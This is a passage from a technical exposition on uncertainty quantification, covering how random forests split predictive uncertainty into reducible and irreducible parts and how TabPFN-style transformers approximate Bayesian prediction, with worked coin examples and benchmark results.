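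One can also predict disagreement on large training sets from disagreement on smaller ones. In the problem with two crescents, Rosso and colleagues fitted a power law to the disagreement on training sets of up to a few thousand points and extended it to a million. The extrapolation closely matched the disagreement they then measured. The same approach would have failed for the ResNet18 ensembles on CIFAR10 if the fit had used only training sets of fewer than a thousand images, because disagreement was still rising at those sizes.

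## Random forests: resampled trees and the uncertainty they report

Random forests keep the step that deep ensembles dropped. Each tree learns from its own random resample of the data, so the members can disagree even about a coin. Breiman (2001), in *Random Forests*, set out the standard recipe for classification:

1. Draw a bootstrap sample, which means picking $n$ cases at random from the $n$ training cases with replacement. Some cases appear several times, and about a third don't appear at all.
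2. At each node of the tree, choose a few features at random and find the split on one of them that best separates the classes.
3. Keep splitting until the tree reaches its maximum size, usually with a single class in every leaf, and don't prune it.
4. Repeat for a large number of trees (Breiman mostly used 100) and let them vote.

In a letter-recognition task with 26 classes, Breiman estimated that the individual trees had an error rate of 19.8%, while the forest misclassified 3.5% of test cases. He also proved that a forest's error converges to a limit as the number of trees grows, so adding trees does not cause overfitting.

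A random forest can estimate a probability from the share of trees that vote for a class or from the average frequency of that class in the leaves. Suppose three trees sort a patient into leaves where 60%, 70% and 40% of the training cases are positive. Two of the three trees vote "positive", so the vote share is 0.667, while the leaf frequencies average 0.567. Olson and Wyner (2018), in *Making Sense of Random Forest Probabilities*, point out that a vote share need not resemble a probability. If the true probability were 0.7 and every leaf estimated it accurately, every tree would vote "positive" and the vote share would be 1.

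Averaging the frequencies avoids this problem, but the forest's probabilities can still be wrong. Olson and Wyner simulated 1,000 cases with 50 features, where the probability of a positive label was 0.3 or 0.7 depending on the first feature and the other 49 features were noise. When each split could choose among 30 random features, the forest's probabilities centred on 0.3 and 0.7. When each split could use only one random feature, they moved towards 0.5, because the trees mixed cases from both groups. Both forests reached the lowest possible error rate, 30%, so comparing their accuracy would not have revealed the difference. Olson and Wyner report the same outcome with averaged frequencies, even on a very large training set.

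### Resampling the coin

A coin has no features to split on, so each tree is a single leaf of ten resampled flips. After seven heads in ten, the trees' frequencies have a mean of 0.7 and a variance of $0.7 \times 0.3/10 = 0.021$, close to the Bayesian posterior variance of 0.0171. If each leaf uses the corrected estimate $(k+1)/(n+K)$, the mean is 0.667, matching the Bayesian prediction, and the variance is 0.0146. After 700 heads in 1,000 flips, the bootstrap and Bayesian variances are both 0.00021. For a coin, then, the spread of the trees estimates reducible uncertainty well and shrinks at the right rate, but only because the trees have no splits.

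### What more trees can remove

Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of one tree's prediction for a given case, over all the training sets that might have arisen and all the tree's random choices. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between two trees grown from the same training set. The variance of an average of $B$ trees $T_1,\dots,T_B$ contains $B$ variances and $B(B-1)$ covariances, so

$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^B T_b\Big) = \frac{B\sigma^2 + B(B-1)\rho\sigma^2}{B^2} = \rho\sigma^2 + \frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{B}.$$

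*On the Robustness of Decision Tree Learning under Label Noise* (2016) credits this formula to a textbook by Trevor Hastie and colleagues. Adding trees shrinks only the second term, because the first comes from the training set that all the trees share. For ten flips of a coin with a true bias of 0.7, $\sigma^2$ is 0.0399 and $\rho$ is 0.526, so the variance is $0.021 + 0.0189/B$. A hundred trees bring it down to 0.0212, close to its lower limit of 0.021.

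The trees in one forest share a fixed training set, so the variance between them is on average $(1-\rho)\sigma^2$, the part of the formula that averaging removes. The forest's sensitivity to the training set is $\rho\sigma^2$, which the spread of the trees doesn't measure. The two happen to be nearly equal for the coin, but they can move in opposite directions. Suppose that giving each split fewer features to choose from lowers $\rho$ from 0.5 to 0.2 and raises $\sigma^2$ from 0.10 to 0.11. The variance between trees then rises from 0.05 to 0.088, while the variance of a large forest falls from 0.05 to 0.022.

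In *Confidence Intervals for Random Forests*, Wager, Hastie and Efron (2013) measured the correlation between trees and the variance of individual trees on about 20,000 records of California house prices with eight features. The trees became more correlated as each split got more features to choose from, but individual trees became much more variable when each split had very few. The forest's variance was lowest when each split could choose from four features.

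Whole forests grown from the same data agree more as they get larger, because the second term vanishes. Kirsch found the same growing agreement among sub-ensembles of neural networks. *Modelling magnetic material properties with uncertainty-aware neural networks* (2026) measures epistemic uncertainty by the spread of 200 forests of 100 trees, but combines them by bagging. Each forest therefore gets its own resample of the data, so enlarging the forests would not make this spread vanish.

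### Fully grown trees

In Breiman's method, each leaf has a single label, so every tree gives a probability of 0 or 1 and has zero entropy. If 70% of the trees vote "positive", the forest's entropy is 0.88 bits. The usual decomposition subtracts the trees' average entropy, which is zero, so all 0.88 bits count as reducible.

It would do so even if the labels were pure noise. Suppose every case is positive with probability 0.7 regardless of its features, and the leaves of different trees hold unrelated cases. With $k$ cases in each leaf, the leaf frequencies have a variance of $0.21/k$, and the total predictive variance of 0.21 splits as follows.

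| Cases per leaf | Average variance within a leaf ("irreducible") | Variance between trees ("reducible") |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.210 |
| 5 | 0.168 | 0.042 |
| 10 | 0.189 | 0.021 |
| 100 | 0.208 | 0.002 |

The correct split is 0.21 and zero in every row. The split the forest reports depends on the leaf size, which the user chooses, and not on the size of the dataset. If the user keeps ten cases per leaf and collects a thousand times as much data, the trees will have more leaves, but their predictions will differ as much as before.

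The same holds without the simplifying assumption in a forest with a single feature. A fully grown tree then predicts the label of the nearest case in its resample. The nearest training case is in about 63% of the resamples and decides the vote in those. The second nearest decides it in another 23%, the third in 9%, and so on. These shares are practically the same for a hundred training cases as for a hundred million. The vote share is therefore a weighted average of a few noisy labels, and its variance around 0.7 stays at 0.097 however many cases are added. The variance between trees still averages 0.113, even though all of it counts as reducible.

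Larger leaves give better estimates of class frequencies but mix cases that differ. Shaker and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Random Forest Calibration*, illustrate this trade-off with a few points on a line, scoring predictions by the Brier score summed over both classes. The expected loss is 0.50 with no split, 0.38 with one split and about 0.75 with a fully grown tree. Of this loss, 0.35 is unavoidable because the labels are random. They then trained forests on two overlapping clouds of points, for which they could compute the true probabilities. Of the maximum depths 2, 4 and 8, a depth of 4 gave the best probabilities. When the clouds overlapped completely, so that the labels were pure noise, the best tree had no splits. When overlap was high and features were few, forests with default settings gave probabilities that were too extreme, and using five times as many trees did not fix this. With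 more features, the trees became more diverse and the problem eased.

### Two measures built on leaves

In their first paper on forests, Shaker and Hüllermeier limited trees to a depth of 10 and replaced raw frequencies with the corrected estimate, so a leaf with one positive case gives a probability of 2/3 instead of 1. The correction reverses the result for fully grown trees. If 70% of the trees give 2/3 and the rest give 1/3, the average is 0.567, with an entropy of 0.99 bits. Each tree has an entropy of 0.92 bits, so only 0.07 bits count as reducible. The votes are the same whether the labels are noise or the features determine them exactly. The reducible figure is nearly right in the first case but badly wrong in the second, because enough data would then remove all the uncertainty.

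Their second measure ignores disagreement between trees and looks at how much evidence each leaf contains. For a leaf with $k$ positives among $n$ cases, let $r(\theta)$ be the likelihood $\theta^k(1-\theta)^{n-k}$ divided by its maximum. The two classes receive the support

$$s_1 = \max_\theta \min\{r(\theta),\, 2\theta-1\}, \qquad s_0 = \max_\theta \min\{r(\theta),\, 1-2\theta\}.$$

A class has high support if some probability $\theta$ both fits the leaf well and clearly favours that class. Epistemic uncertainty is the smaller of the two classes' supports, and aleatoric uncertainty is one minus the larger. Both range from 0 to 1, and the forest averages each over its trees.

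| Leaf | Epistemic | Aleatoric |
|---|---|---|
| no cases | 1 | 0 |
| 1 positive | 0.33 | 0 |
| 7 positives in 10 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| 700 positives in 1,000 | 0.00 | 0.56 |

More data shrink this epistemic value only if they put more training examples in each leaf. A depth limit of 10 ensures this because it caps each tree at 1,024 leaves, but it also prevents the trees from learning finer distinctions. Any error from overly coarse leaves is counted as aleatoric, although deeper trees could remove it. In fully grown trees, most leaves stay small however large the dataset becomes, so the epistemic value stays well above zero.

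Shaker and Hüllermeier tested both measures with forests of 50 trees and reported detailed results for two medical datasets, spect and diabetes. They trained on 70% of each dataset, let the forest abstain on the test cases where its uncertainty was highest, and averaged the accuracy on the remaining cases over 100 random splits. Accuracy rose as the forest abstained more often, with either measure and either kind of uncertainty, and they found no systematic difference between the measures. A neural network that randomly switched off connections did about as well as the forests. Abstention tests only whether a measure ranks the hard cases as more uncertain. The training sets did not grow, so the experiment can't show whether the epistemic value predicts a reduction in uncertainty from more data.

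Shaker and Hüllermeier's later comparison treats the trees as hypotheses with equal prior probability and weights each by the likelihood of the training data. This is closer to conditioning, but with only ten trees the weights can become very uneven. If one tree gives each of 500 training labels 1% more probability than another does, it gets about 145 times the weight. As data accumulate, disagreement shrinks because one tree gets most of the weight, even if that tree predicts poorly. Shaker and Hüllermeier compared this scheme with one that allows a set of priors, in which each tree's prior weight can range from half to twice the equal share. The two schemes performed almost identically in abstention tests based on total uncertainty. When the parts of uncertainty were tested separately, some measures based on sets of priors did better, while those obtained by subtracting one measure from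 another did poorly.

### The sampling variance of the whole forest

Statisticians usually ask how much a forest's prediction would change with a new training set, which is the $\rho\sigma^2$ that disagreement misses. One could train many forests on resampled data, as in the study of magnetic materials, but Wager and colleagues estimate it from the trees of a single forest. Let $N_i$ be the number of times case $i$ appears in a tree's resample, $t$ the tree's prediction, $\bar t$ the average over all trees, and $\bar t_{(-i)}$ the average over trees whose resample lacks case $i$. The two estimates are

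$$\hat V_{IJ} = \sum_{i=1}^n \mathrm{Cov}(N_i, t)^2, \qquad \hat V_{J} = \frac{n-1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \big(\bar t_{(-i)} - \bar t\,\big)^2.$$

The first, the infinitesimal jackknife, measures how the prediction responds to a slight change in the weight of a case. The second, the jackknife, measures how the prediction changes when a case is removed. With seven heads in ten flips and unlimited trees, removing a head changes the frequency of heads from 0.7 to 0.667, and removing a tail changes it to 0.778, so the jackknife gives a variance of 0.0233. The infinitesimal jackknife gives 0.021.

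Too few trees inflate both estimates. The infinitesimal jackknife is too high by about $n\hat v/B$, where $\hat v$ is the variance between trees, and the jackknife by about 1.7 times as much. With 1,000 training cases and 100 trees, the infinitesimal jackknife's error is about ten times the variance between trees, which would be much larger than the variance being estimated. Wager and colleagues subtract this error, which reduces the number of trees needed from the order of $n^{1.5}$ to the order of $n$. A smaller bias remains even with unlimited trees, because the jackknife exaggerates the effects of interactions between cases and the infinitesimal version leaves them out. They suggest averaging the two estimates when this bias matters. In a prostate cancer example with a different resampled predictor, the estimates were 0.093 and 0.067, and the average was 0.08.

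A prediction can be accurate even when its sampling variance is large. A forest trained on 314 cars predicted the fuel consumption of the 1982 Dodge Rampage almost exactly, at about 32 miles per gallon, but with a standard error of 2. The Rampage is a cross between a car and a truck, and Wager and colleagues suspect that the standard error was large because the forest did not consistently group it with either.

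A forest's prediction can have low sampling variance but high predictive uncertainty, which a change of settings can sometimes reduce without new data. Wager and colleagues trained forests on 3,065 emails with 57 features to recognise spam. With five features available at each split, almost all predictions had standard errors below 0.1. With 19, the forest mostly made the same decisions but with more extreme probabilities, and it was about equally accurate (95.2% against 95.1%). The five-feature forest had been giving middling probabilities to emails that the data could classify confidently. Wager and colleagues expect that much more data would still not have moved such an email to a clear vote in that forest.

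More data shrinks the sampling variance under suitable conditions. *Asymptotic Theory for Random Forests* (2014) proves that, for a large class of forests, predictions converge to the truth and the infinitesimal jackknife can estimate their variance. According to *Confidence and Uncertainty Assessment for Distributional Random Forests* (2023), the crucial step in such proofs is to show that the size of the leaf around any given point shrinks to zero as the data grow.

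### Quantile forests

A forest that predicts a number, such as a house price, normally keeps only the average outcome in each leaf. Quantile regression forests (Meinshausen, 2006) keep all the outcomes. Each training case receives a weight $w_i(x)$, its share of the leaf that contains $x$, averaged over the trees. The estimated probability that the outcome is at most $y$ is the total weight of the training cases with outcomes of at most $y$.

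Suppose one tree puts a house in a leaf with prices of 20 and 22, and another puts it in a leaf with prices of 22 and 30. The forest's distribution gives 22 a probability of one half and the other two prices a quarter each. Its variance is 14.75, of which 8.5 is the average variance within a leaf and 6.25 is the variance between the trees' means of 21 and 26. A quantile forest reports the total but doesn't show how much of it more data would remove.

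Meinshausen grew 1,000 trees, with more than ten cases in each leaf, on 506 records of Boston house prices. The 95% intervals contained 98% of the held-out prices, all but 10. Their widths varied greatly from house to house, which made it possible to tell which prices were easy to predict.

Meinshausen also proved that the estimated distribution converges to the true one. More data therefore reduces the error in the intervals but not necessarily their width, and an interval that was too narrow will widen. The theorem assumes that the number of cases in every leaf grows without limit while each leaf's share of the dataset goes to zero. The first condition makes the sum of the squared weights go to zero, so that no single noisy outcome matters. In the forest with one feature and fully grown trees, that sum stays at 0.46. Meinshausen suggests that a longer proof might do without the first condition,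 but this example implies that it can't be dropped for every forest.

The theorem also assumes that training cases cover the whole range of features. For a case outside that range, a tree uses its outermost leaf. If the largest house in the training data has 300 square metres, the forest gives a house of 3,000 square metres the same distribution as one of 300, and its trees disagree no more about the larger house. *Multivariate Uncertainty Quantification with Tomographic Quantile Forests* (2025) concludes that trees are poorly suited to measuring epistemic uncertainty, and recommends its own forests mainly for aleatoric uncertainty.

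### Bayesian readings, and what happens when a forest regrows

Researchers often treat the trees as draws from a posterior, as *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) does when it separates the two kinds of uncertainty. Taddy, Chen and colleagues (2015) make this interpretation precise in *Bayesian and Empirical Bayesian Forests*. The tree-growing procedure would produce one particular tree if it were applied to the entire population, and we are unsure of that tree because we are unsure of the population. They put a prior on the probabilities of a finite list of possible cases and take the limit in which the prior carries no information. To sample from the posterior, they give each observed case a random weight from an exponential distribution and grow a tree on the weighted data. An ordinary forest differs only in using whole-number weights, which are the number of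 times each case appears in a bootstrap sample.

For the coin, the random weights give a $\mathrm{Beta}(7,3)$ distribution with variance 0.0191, the same result as Pólya's urn. The two kinds of forest predict almost equally well. The Bayesian forest's error was about 1% lower on simulated data and 0.5% lower on California house prices.

The uncertainty here is about which tree the population would produce, and more data should shrink it. This posterior has the guarantee of exact conditioning if the tree-growing procedure is a fixed function of the population, with a minimum leaf size set as a share of the population. But the limiting prior gives zero probability to unseen cases, so the guarantee covers only futures in which every new case copies an existing one. Taddy and colleagues suspect that this makes forests overfit small datasets. *Generalized Bayesian Ensemble Survival Tree (GBEST)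 model* (2025), which predicts the time until an event such as death, restores an informative prior by mixing in imagined cases.

A different approach makes the trees the parameters of a model. Bayesian additive regression trees, or BART, add up many small trees and assume normally distributed errors with constant variance. BART is updated by ordinary conditioning, so expected uncertainty cannot rise under the model. The risk is misspecification. BART clearly beat both kinds of forest on simulated data that satisfied its assumption, but its error on the California prices was 13% higher than the Bayesian forest's. *Dirichlet Process Mixtures of Trees with Gaussian Process Splits* (2026) derives the random forest as a limiting case of another Bayesian model. In that limit every tree has the same weight whatever the data, whereas conditioning would reweight the trees as data arrive.

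An ordinary random forest is regrown from scratch when new data arrive, and this can raise its predictive uncertainty on average, even when the average is computed with the forest's own probabilities. Suppose a clinic records only the sex of its patients and whether they are ill, and has seen 20 women, none of them ill, and four men, two of them ill. A tree that requires at least five cases in each leaf can't yet split by sex. For the next man it predicts a probability of illness of $2/24 = 0.083$, with a variance of 0.076. Once his result is known, the tree can split, and its prediction for another man becomes 3/5 if he was ill or 2/5 if he wasn't. Either result raises the variance to 0.24.

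Resampling smooths the jump but doesn't remove the problem. With the same minimum leaf size and unlimited trees, the forest first gives a man a probability of 0.223, because 37% of the resamples contain five or more men. After the new man's result is added, the probability is 0.379 if he was ill and 0.253 if he was not. Weighted by the forest's own probabilities, these average 0.281 rather than 0.223, and the expected variance rises from 0.173 to 0.199. The martingale property fails because the minimum leaf size is a count, so the procedure treats the same population differently as the sample grows, much as the cautious forecaster's prior changed between flips. The new forest is better, since the old one mostly lumped men with women. But anyone who read the disagreement between the old trees as reducible uncertainty would have expected the variance to fall.

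## TabPFN: a transformer trained to imitate Bayesian prediction

TabPFN is a transformer, the type of network behind large language models. Its input is a table of labelled examples, called the context, together with the features of a new case. One run of the network, called a forward pass, returns a probability distribution for the new case's label. Adding data only requires a longer context, whereas a random forest has to be grown again.

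TabPFN is the best-known prior-data fitted network, a kind of model that Samuel Müller and colleagues introduced in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (2021). Training repeats four steps:

1. Draw a task from a prior, for example a coin with a random bias.
2. Simulate a dataset from the task and hide some of the labels.
3. Let the network predict the hidden labels from the visible examples, and compute the log loss.
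4. Adjust the weights to lower that loss.

### Why log loss leads to the Bayesian prediction

Suppose every task is a coin whose probability of heads is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the network sees ten flips and predicts the eleventh. Of all the simulated sequences that begin with seven heads in ten flips, two thirds continue with a head. The network can't tell which of these sequences came from which coin, so it minimises its average log loss on them by predicting heads with probability 0.667. This is the mean of the posterior, $\mathrm{Beta}(8,4)$, even though training never computes that posterior.

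The general argument is just as short. Write $D$ for the context, $x$ for the features of the new case, $p(y\mid x,D)$ for the Bayesian predictive distribution under the prior over tasks, and $q(y\mid x,D)$ for the network's output. Among simulated datasets with the same $D$ and $x$, the hidden labels follow $p$. The average loss is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[-\log q(y\mid x,D)] = \mathbb{E}_{D,x}\big[H[p(\cdot\mid x,D)]\big] + \mathbb{E}_{D,x}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid x,D)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid x,D)\big)\big].$$

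The weights affect only the second term, which is zero when $q$ equals $p$. Ng and colleagues trace the result to a 1975 paper by John Aitchison, who proved that the Bayesian predictive distribution has the smallest average divergence from the true one.

The proof concerns the best possible network. In *TabCUQ*, Shi, Liu and Guo (2026) list three reasons why a trained one may miss the target: the architecture may be too limited, the number of training datasets is finite, and the optimisation is imperfect. On simple tasks the match can be close. In *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) trained a transformer on flips of coins with uniformly distributed biases and used forward sampling to recover its implicit beliefs. When the sampling started from no data, the long-run frequencies of heads roughly followed the uniform prior. When it started from 32 flips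 with five heads, they roughly followed $\mathrm{Beta}(6,28)$, the exact posterior.

A network may learn a different prior from the one its designers intended. If the training tasks come from a fixed list, the Bayesian solution puts prior probability only on the tasks in that list. Earlier researchers found that transformers memorise a short list, but when trained on a long one they predict as if any similar task were possible, even though memorising would give a lower training loss. With lists of intermediate length, a network may generalise at first and memorise later in training. Aswadi and colleagues saw the same patterns in the recovered beliefs.

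TabPFN's prior covers far more than coins, with synthetic tables that come mainly from random causal models and random neural networks. Its predictions don't depend on the order of the rows, which suits exchangeable data. For numerical outcomes, it divides the range into bins and predicts a probability for each. The Bayesian derivation best fits versions trained only on synthetic tables, such as the one Ng and colleagues used. The developers have fine-tuned later versions on real datasets.

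### What one forward pass leaves out

For seven heads in ten flips, an ideal network returns a probability of 0.667 for heads, which gives a predictive variance of 0.2222. More flips could remove 0.0171 of that variance, but you can't tell that from the output. *Uncertainty Quantification for Prior-Data Fitted Networks using Martingale Posteriors* (Nagler and Rügamer, 2025) points out that every such network's distribution for the next label mixes reducible and irreducible uncertainty, so it gives no error bar for a predicted mean or probability.

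If the network were exactly Bayesian, a second forward pass would be enough to find the reducible variance for the coin, since it can be calculated from the probability of two tails in a row. Adding an imaginary tail to the context raises the probability of tails by 0.051, and multiplying this by the original probability of tails gives the reducible variance, $0.333 \times 0.051 = 0.0171$. But an error of 0.01 in the second prediction changes this result by about a fifth, while raising the log loss of that prediction by only 0.0002 nats. After 700 heads in 1,000 flips, the imaginary tail raises the probability by only 0.0007, so an error of 0.001 would be larger than the rise itself. Training can therefore make predictions very accurate and still leave the changes between them badly wrong.

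Forward sampling depends on those changes, and TabPFN's changes do not satisfy the martingale property. Ng and colleagues also tested the weaker condition of Battiston and Cappello, which allows drift if its total is finite. They started from 100 cases with two features and a binary label, simulated labels for more cases until there were 1,100, and added up the gaps between each prediction and the expected value of the next one. The total kept growing, but by the end the gaps were so small that rounding errors could explain them, so the test doesn't show that the predictions fail to converge.

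In response, Nagler and Rügamer stop using TabPFN after its first prediction, while Ng and colleagues keep using it and test whether the results are usable.

### Replacing TabPFN after the first prediction

Nagler and Rügamer made the switch for two reasons. A transformer lacks the martingale property, and it is slow to run on ever longer contexts because simulating $N$ further cases takes a number of operations that grows at least as fast as $N^3$.

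Their method fixes the features $x$ of one case and takes TabPFN's probability $P_0(y)$ that the outcome is at most $y$. Step $k$ draws an outcome $y_k$ from the current distribution and then sets

$$P_k(y) = (1-\alpha_k)\,P_{k-1}(y) + \alpha_k\,H\big(P_{k-1}(y),\,P_{k-1}(y_k)\big), \qquad \alpha_k = \Big(\frac{2}{n+k}\Big)^{\beta}.$$

The function $H$ comes from a Gaussian copula, a formula for linking two variables without changing their separate distributions. With the recommended settings, $H$ is close to a step from 0 to 1 at the drawn outcome $y_k$, so each update moves a share $\alpha_k$ of the probability to values near $y_k$. The average of $H$ over the possible draws is $P_{k-1}(y)$, so the martingale property holds exactly.

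The exponent $\beta$ determines how fast the spread shrinks with the number of training cases $n$. Nagler and Rügamer prove a bound on the spread proportional to $n^{-(\beta-1/2)}$ and recommend $\beta = 1/2 + 2/(1.1d+4)$ for $d$ features. With this choice, halving the bound takes about six times as much data for one feature and 181 times as much for ten. With $\beta = 1$, it would take four times as much in either case.

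This choice greatly changes how much uncertainty counts as reducible. If we treat $H$ as an exact step, each update multiplies the average remaining variance $p(1-p)$ of an event with probability $p$ by $1-\alpha_k^2$. With 200 training cases and ten features, the product of these factors over unlimited updates is 0.11, so 89% of the variance would be reducible. With $\beta = 1$ the figure is 2%. TabPFN's prediction is the same in both calculations.

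Nagler and Rügamer chose the slower rate because flexible regression methods learn slowly when there are many features, and because their estimates are biased as well as variable. In a simulation with ten features, intervals computed with $\beta=1$ missed the truth far too often. The wide spread is a sensible allowance for error, but its rate of decline comes from a formula and doesn't measure how TabPFN learns.

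The tests used eight real datasets, with 20% of each as the context. The true medians were unknown, so a second TabPFN prediction, based on the other 80%, served as the reference. The new method's 90% intervals for the median contained the reference in 70% to 100% of cases, depending on the dataset. Bootstrap intervals, from running TabPFN on resampled contexts, did so in 62% to 87%. On the concrete-strength data, the new method's intervals had an average width of 0.95 and 90% coverage, while the bootstrap intervals had an average width of 0.51 and 62% coverage. Since the reference came from the same frozen network, these tests can't detect errors that TabPFN makes with both contexts.

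Simulated data avoid this problem because the truth is known. Coverage was about right there too, although it fell to around 80% in some settings with only 50 training cases. The intervals narrowed as data accumulated, but with several features they did so much more slowly than those of an exact posterior that used the true structure of the problem. Narrowing TabPFN's initial distribution lowered the coverage and widening it raised the coverage, so any miscalibration in that distribution carries over to the later intervals.

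### Keeping TabPFN throughout

TabMGP, the method of Ng and colleagues, uses TabPFN at every step. It draws the features of a new case from those already in the table, draws a label from TabPFN's prediction, adds the case to the context, and repeats this 500 times. It then fits an ordinary linear or logistic regression to the completed table. It runs the whole procedure 100 times and reports the spread of the coefficients as the uncertainty. This uncertainty is about a summary of the whole population, whereas Nagler and Rügamer consider the prediction for one case at a time.

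No theorem guarantees that the simulated futures settle, so Ng and colleagues check whether the coefficients stop changing as a simulation continues, whether the resulting region contains the true coefficients often enough, and whether it shrinks around them when there are more real data.

The coefficients had settled after 500 steps in most of 30 test problems, and after 1,000 in the slower ones. A few runs diverged, typically when the original sample had little variety. Settling is weak evidence by itself, because the check only requires the average distance between the simulated and original estimates to level off above zero. After seven heads in ten flips, the cautious forecaster from the coin example would pass with a distance that levels off at 0.2, even though the share of heads ends at one half in all its simulated futures.

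In a more demanding check, Ng and colleagues tested coverage on 100 datasets drawn for each problem, with a target of 95%. TabMGP's coverage was 90% to 100% on the 16 linear regressions and 78% to 100% on the 14 logistic ones. In the table, the size of a region is the sum of the coefficients' variances. The Bayesian bootstrap is forward sampling from the observed frequencies, as in Pólya's urn.

| Problem (training cases) | TabMGP: coverage, size | Bayesian bootstrap | Bayesian regression, diffuse prior |
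|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, normal noise (20) | 100%, 0.45 | 55%, 0.09 | 100%, 1.29 |
| kin8nm, linear (50) | 95%, 0.13 | 77%, 0.09 | 99%, 0.22 |
| Wine, logistic (200) | 93%, 11.0 | 79%, 39.8 | 98%, 33.1 |
| Synthetic, logistic (100) | 78%, 0.88 | 78%, 1.36 | 100%, 1.37 |

With a diffuse prior, Bayesian regression covered the truth at least 96% of the time on every problem. The paper's main comparison uses a version that takes its prior from an estimate based on the same data. This counts the data twice, and coverage was only 9% on the wine data. TabMGP has the advantage of often giving much smaller regions than Bayesian regression with a diffuse prior, presumably because it learned something useful in pretraining, but its region was too small where its coverage fell to 78%.

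Ng and colleagues also adapted Nagler and Rügamer's idea of starting a copula from TabPFN. Coverage was 17% on one energy dataset and above 95% on many others. The copula method was designed for single predictions, so these results don't test its original use.

For the third check, they used a linear problem with little noise, and the coefficients concentrated around the true values as the real sample grew. They could not run a comparable test for classification because it would have needed more than the 10,000 rows their version of TabPFN accepts. The method is also slow, taking 70 to 200 seconds per simulated future on one graphics processor, while Nagler and Rügamer's method takes seconds for hundreds of cases.

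### Reading the spread from past updates

Fortini, Petrone and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Bayes-Filtered Transformers via Bayesian Predictive Inference*, avoid simulating the future altogether. They feed the real data to TabPFN one case at a time and record how much each new case moves the prediction. If $g_k$ is the predicted probability after $k$ cases, the estimated reducible variance after $n$ cases is

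$$\frac{V_n}{n}, \qquad V_n = \frac1n\sum_{k=1}^n k^2\,(g_k-g_{k-1})^2.$$

For the coin, the $k$th flip moves the prediction by roughly the gap between the outcome and the prediction, divided by $k$. Multiplying by $k$ undoes the division, so $V_n$ estimates the variance of a single flip, and $V_n/n$ estimates the variance of an average of $n$ flips. Under the uniform prior, the formula gives 0.0143 for seven heads followed by three tails and 0.0125 for three tails followed by seven heads. The exact value is 0.0171 for any order. The formula relies on a central limit theorem, so it should become more accurate with longer records.

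Their theorem requires less than the martingale property. Expected changes in the prediction can be nonzero if they cancel out over time and fade quickly enough. Transformers trained on coin flips were consistent with the conditions that Fortini and colleagues could check, but the simulations with TabPFN were too noisy to test them.

They also assume that the reducible variance falls as $1/n$. It could fall more slowly, as $1/n^\gamma$ with $\gamma < 1$, but they could not estimate $\gamma$ for TabPFN. If the squared changes shrank at the rate corresponding to $\gamma = 0.5$, the formula's estimate would still fall at the right rate but would be only a third of the true variance.

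Fortini and colleagues compared the methods on simulated data with ten features. The table shows the coverage and average width of 95% intervals across 50 datasets per setting.

| Data | Training cases | Past updates | Bootstrap | Copula (Nagler and Rügamer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 200 | 97%, 0.39 | 93%, 0.42 | 98%, 0.85 |
| Linear | 1,000 | 100%, 0.25 | 91%, 0.30 | 100%, 0.55 |
| Poisson counts | 200 | 87%, 0.07 | 90%, 0.13 | 30%, 0.10 |
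| Poisson counts | 1,000 | 98%, 0.10 | 85%, 0.10 | 7%, 0.00 |

On the linear data, five times as many cases made the intervals from past updates 36% narrower, compared with 55% at a $1/\sqrt n$ rate. On the count data, the same intervals got wider, which improved their coverage. The copula method failed on the count data, which was outside its intended range because its convergence proof assumes a continuous outcome.

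More surprisingly, TabPFN's predictions for cases far from all the training data were close to maximally uncertain, as one would hope, but the method attributed almost none of that uncertainty to a lack of data. This is probably because new cases from the usual region hardly change predictions for distant ones. As in Young's two-region example, a few observations from the distant region might still resolve the uncertainty. Fortini and colleagues suggest that this behavior could be useful in a search for new molecules that should stay close to known ones, but it would be a serious defect when deciding where to explore.

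### Tests of the predictive distribution

Most evaluations of tabular models assess total uncertainty, which can be checked against real outcomes. *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (Johnson, Ben-Jacob and colleagues, June 2026) compared TabPFN 2.5 with Gaussian processes on six mathematical functions and two real datasets. It scored each 95% interval by its width plus 40 times the distance to any outcome that fell outside it, so lower is better. These are the median scores for three functions of ten inputs with very little noise.

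| Function | Gaussian process, 100 cases | TabPFN, 100 cases | Gaussian process, 400 cases | TabPFN, 400 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Griewank | 0.111 | 2.460 | 0.033 | 0.469 |
| Wing weight | 0.073 | 0.167 | 0.033 | 0.082 |
| Rosenbrock | 2.206 | 2.084 | 1.588 | 0.500 |

A Gaussian process has an explicit prior, set by its kernel, which controls how smooth the curves are. The default kernel suited the Griewank and wing-weight functions but not Rosenbrock, where a different kernel greatly improved the results. TabPFN's broad prior never matched a function perfectly, but TabPFN learned something about all of them. Its intervals also narrowed slowly when an outcome was nearly noiseless. With 400 wing-weight cases, they almost always contained the outcome, but their average width was 0.082, about four times what the noise alone required. On another function, which describes buckling, Johnson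 and colleagues found that TabPFN's accuracy stagnated with more data while the Gaussian process kept improving.

Comparisons with decision trees have produced conflicting results. In *High Performance, Low Reliability*, De Melo Costa, Popineau and colleagues (2026) tested four tabular models on 112 classification datasets. They used conformal prediction, which turns a model's probabilities into sets of labels that contain the right one 90% of the time overall. They grouped test cases by set size and measured how often the sets in the worst group contained the right label. This averaged 49% to 52% for the tabular models and 53% to 54% for boosted trees, which build each tree to correct the errors of earlier ones. On 20 synthetic datasets with heavy noise, the gap was much wider, at 61% against 84%. The tabular models still ranked cases more accurately. A worst-group score can depend on a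 handful of cases, so the small gap on real data is weaker evidence than the large one on noisy data.

Results were more favourable in *TabReliBench* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which tested newer models, including TabPFN 3.5, on 160 classification and 81 regression datasets. All 11 tabular models had better average ranks than boosted trees, a standard neural network and BART on accuracy and the Brier score, and all but one did on calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. In regression, the tabular models' 90% intervals covered close to 90% of outcomes. Coverage was slightly lower in the least favourable region of the features, but the drop was small for the best models. Averaging several runs of a model improved its accuracy but did not consistently improve its calibration.

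Despite results like these, the intervals may be wrong for some kinds of cases. *Conformal Prediction and Conditional Coverage for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) gives examples in which TabPFN's own prediction regions covered 88% to 95% of outcomes, and a conformal correction brought them all to about 95%. Good coverage also doesn't imply that the predicted mean is accurate, because noise usually makes up most of an interval's width.

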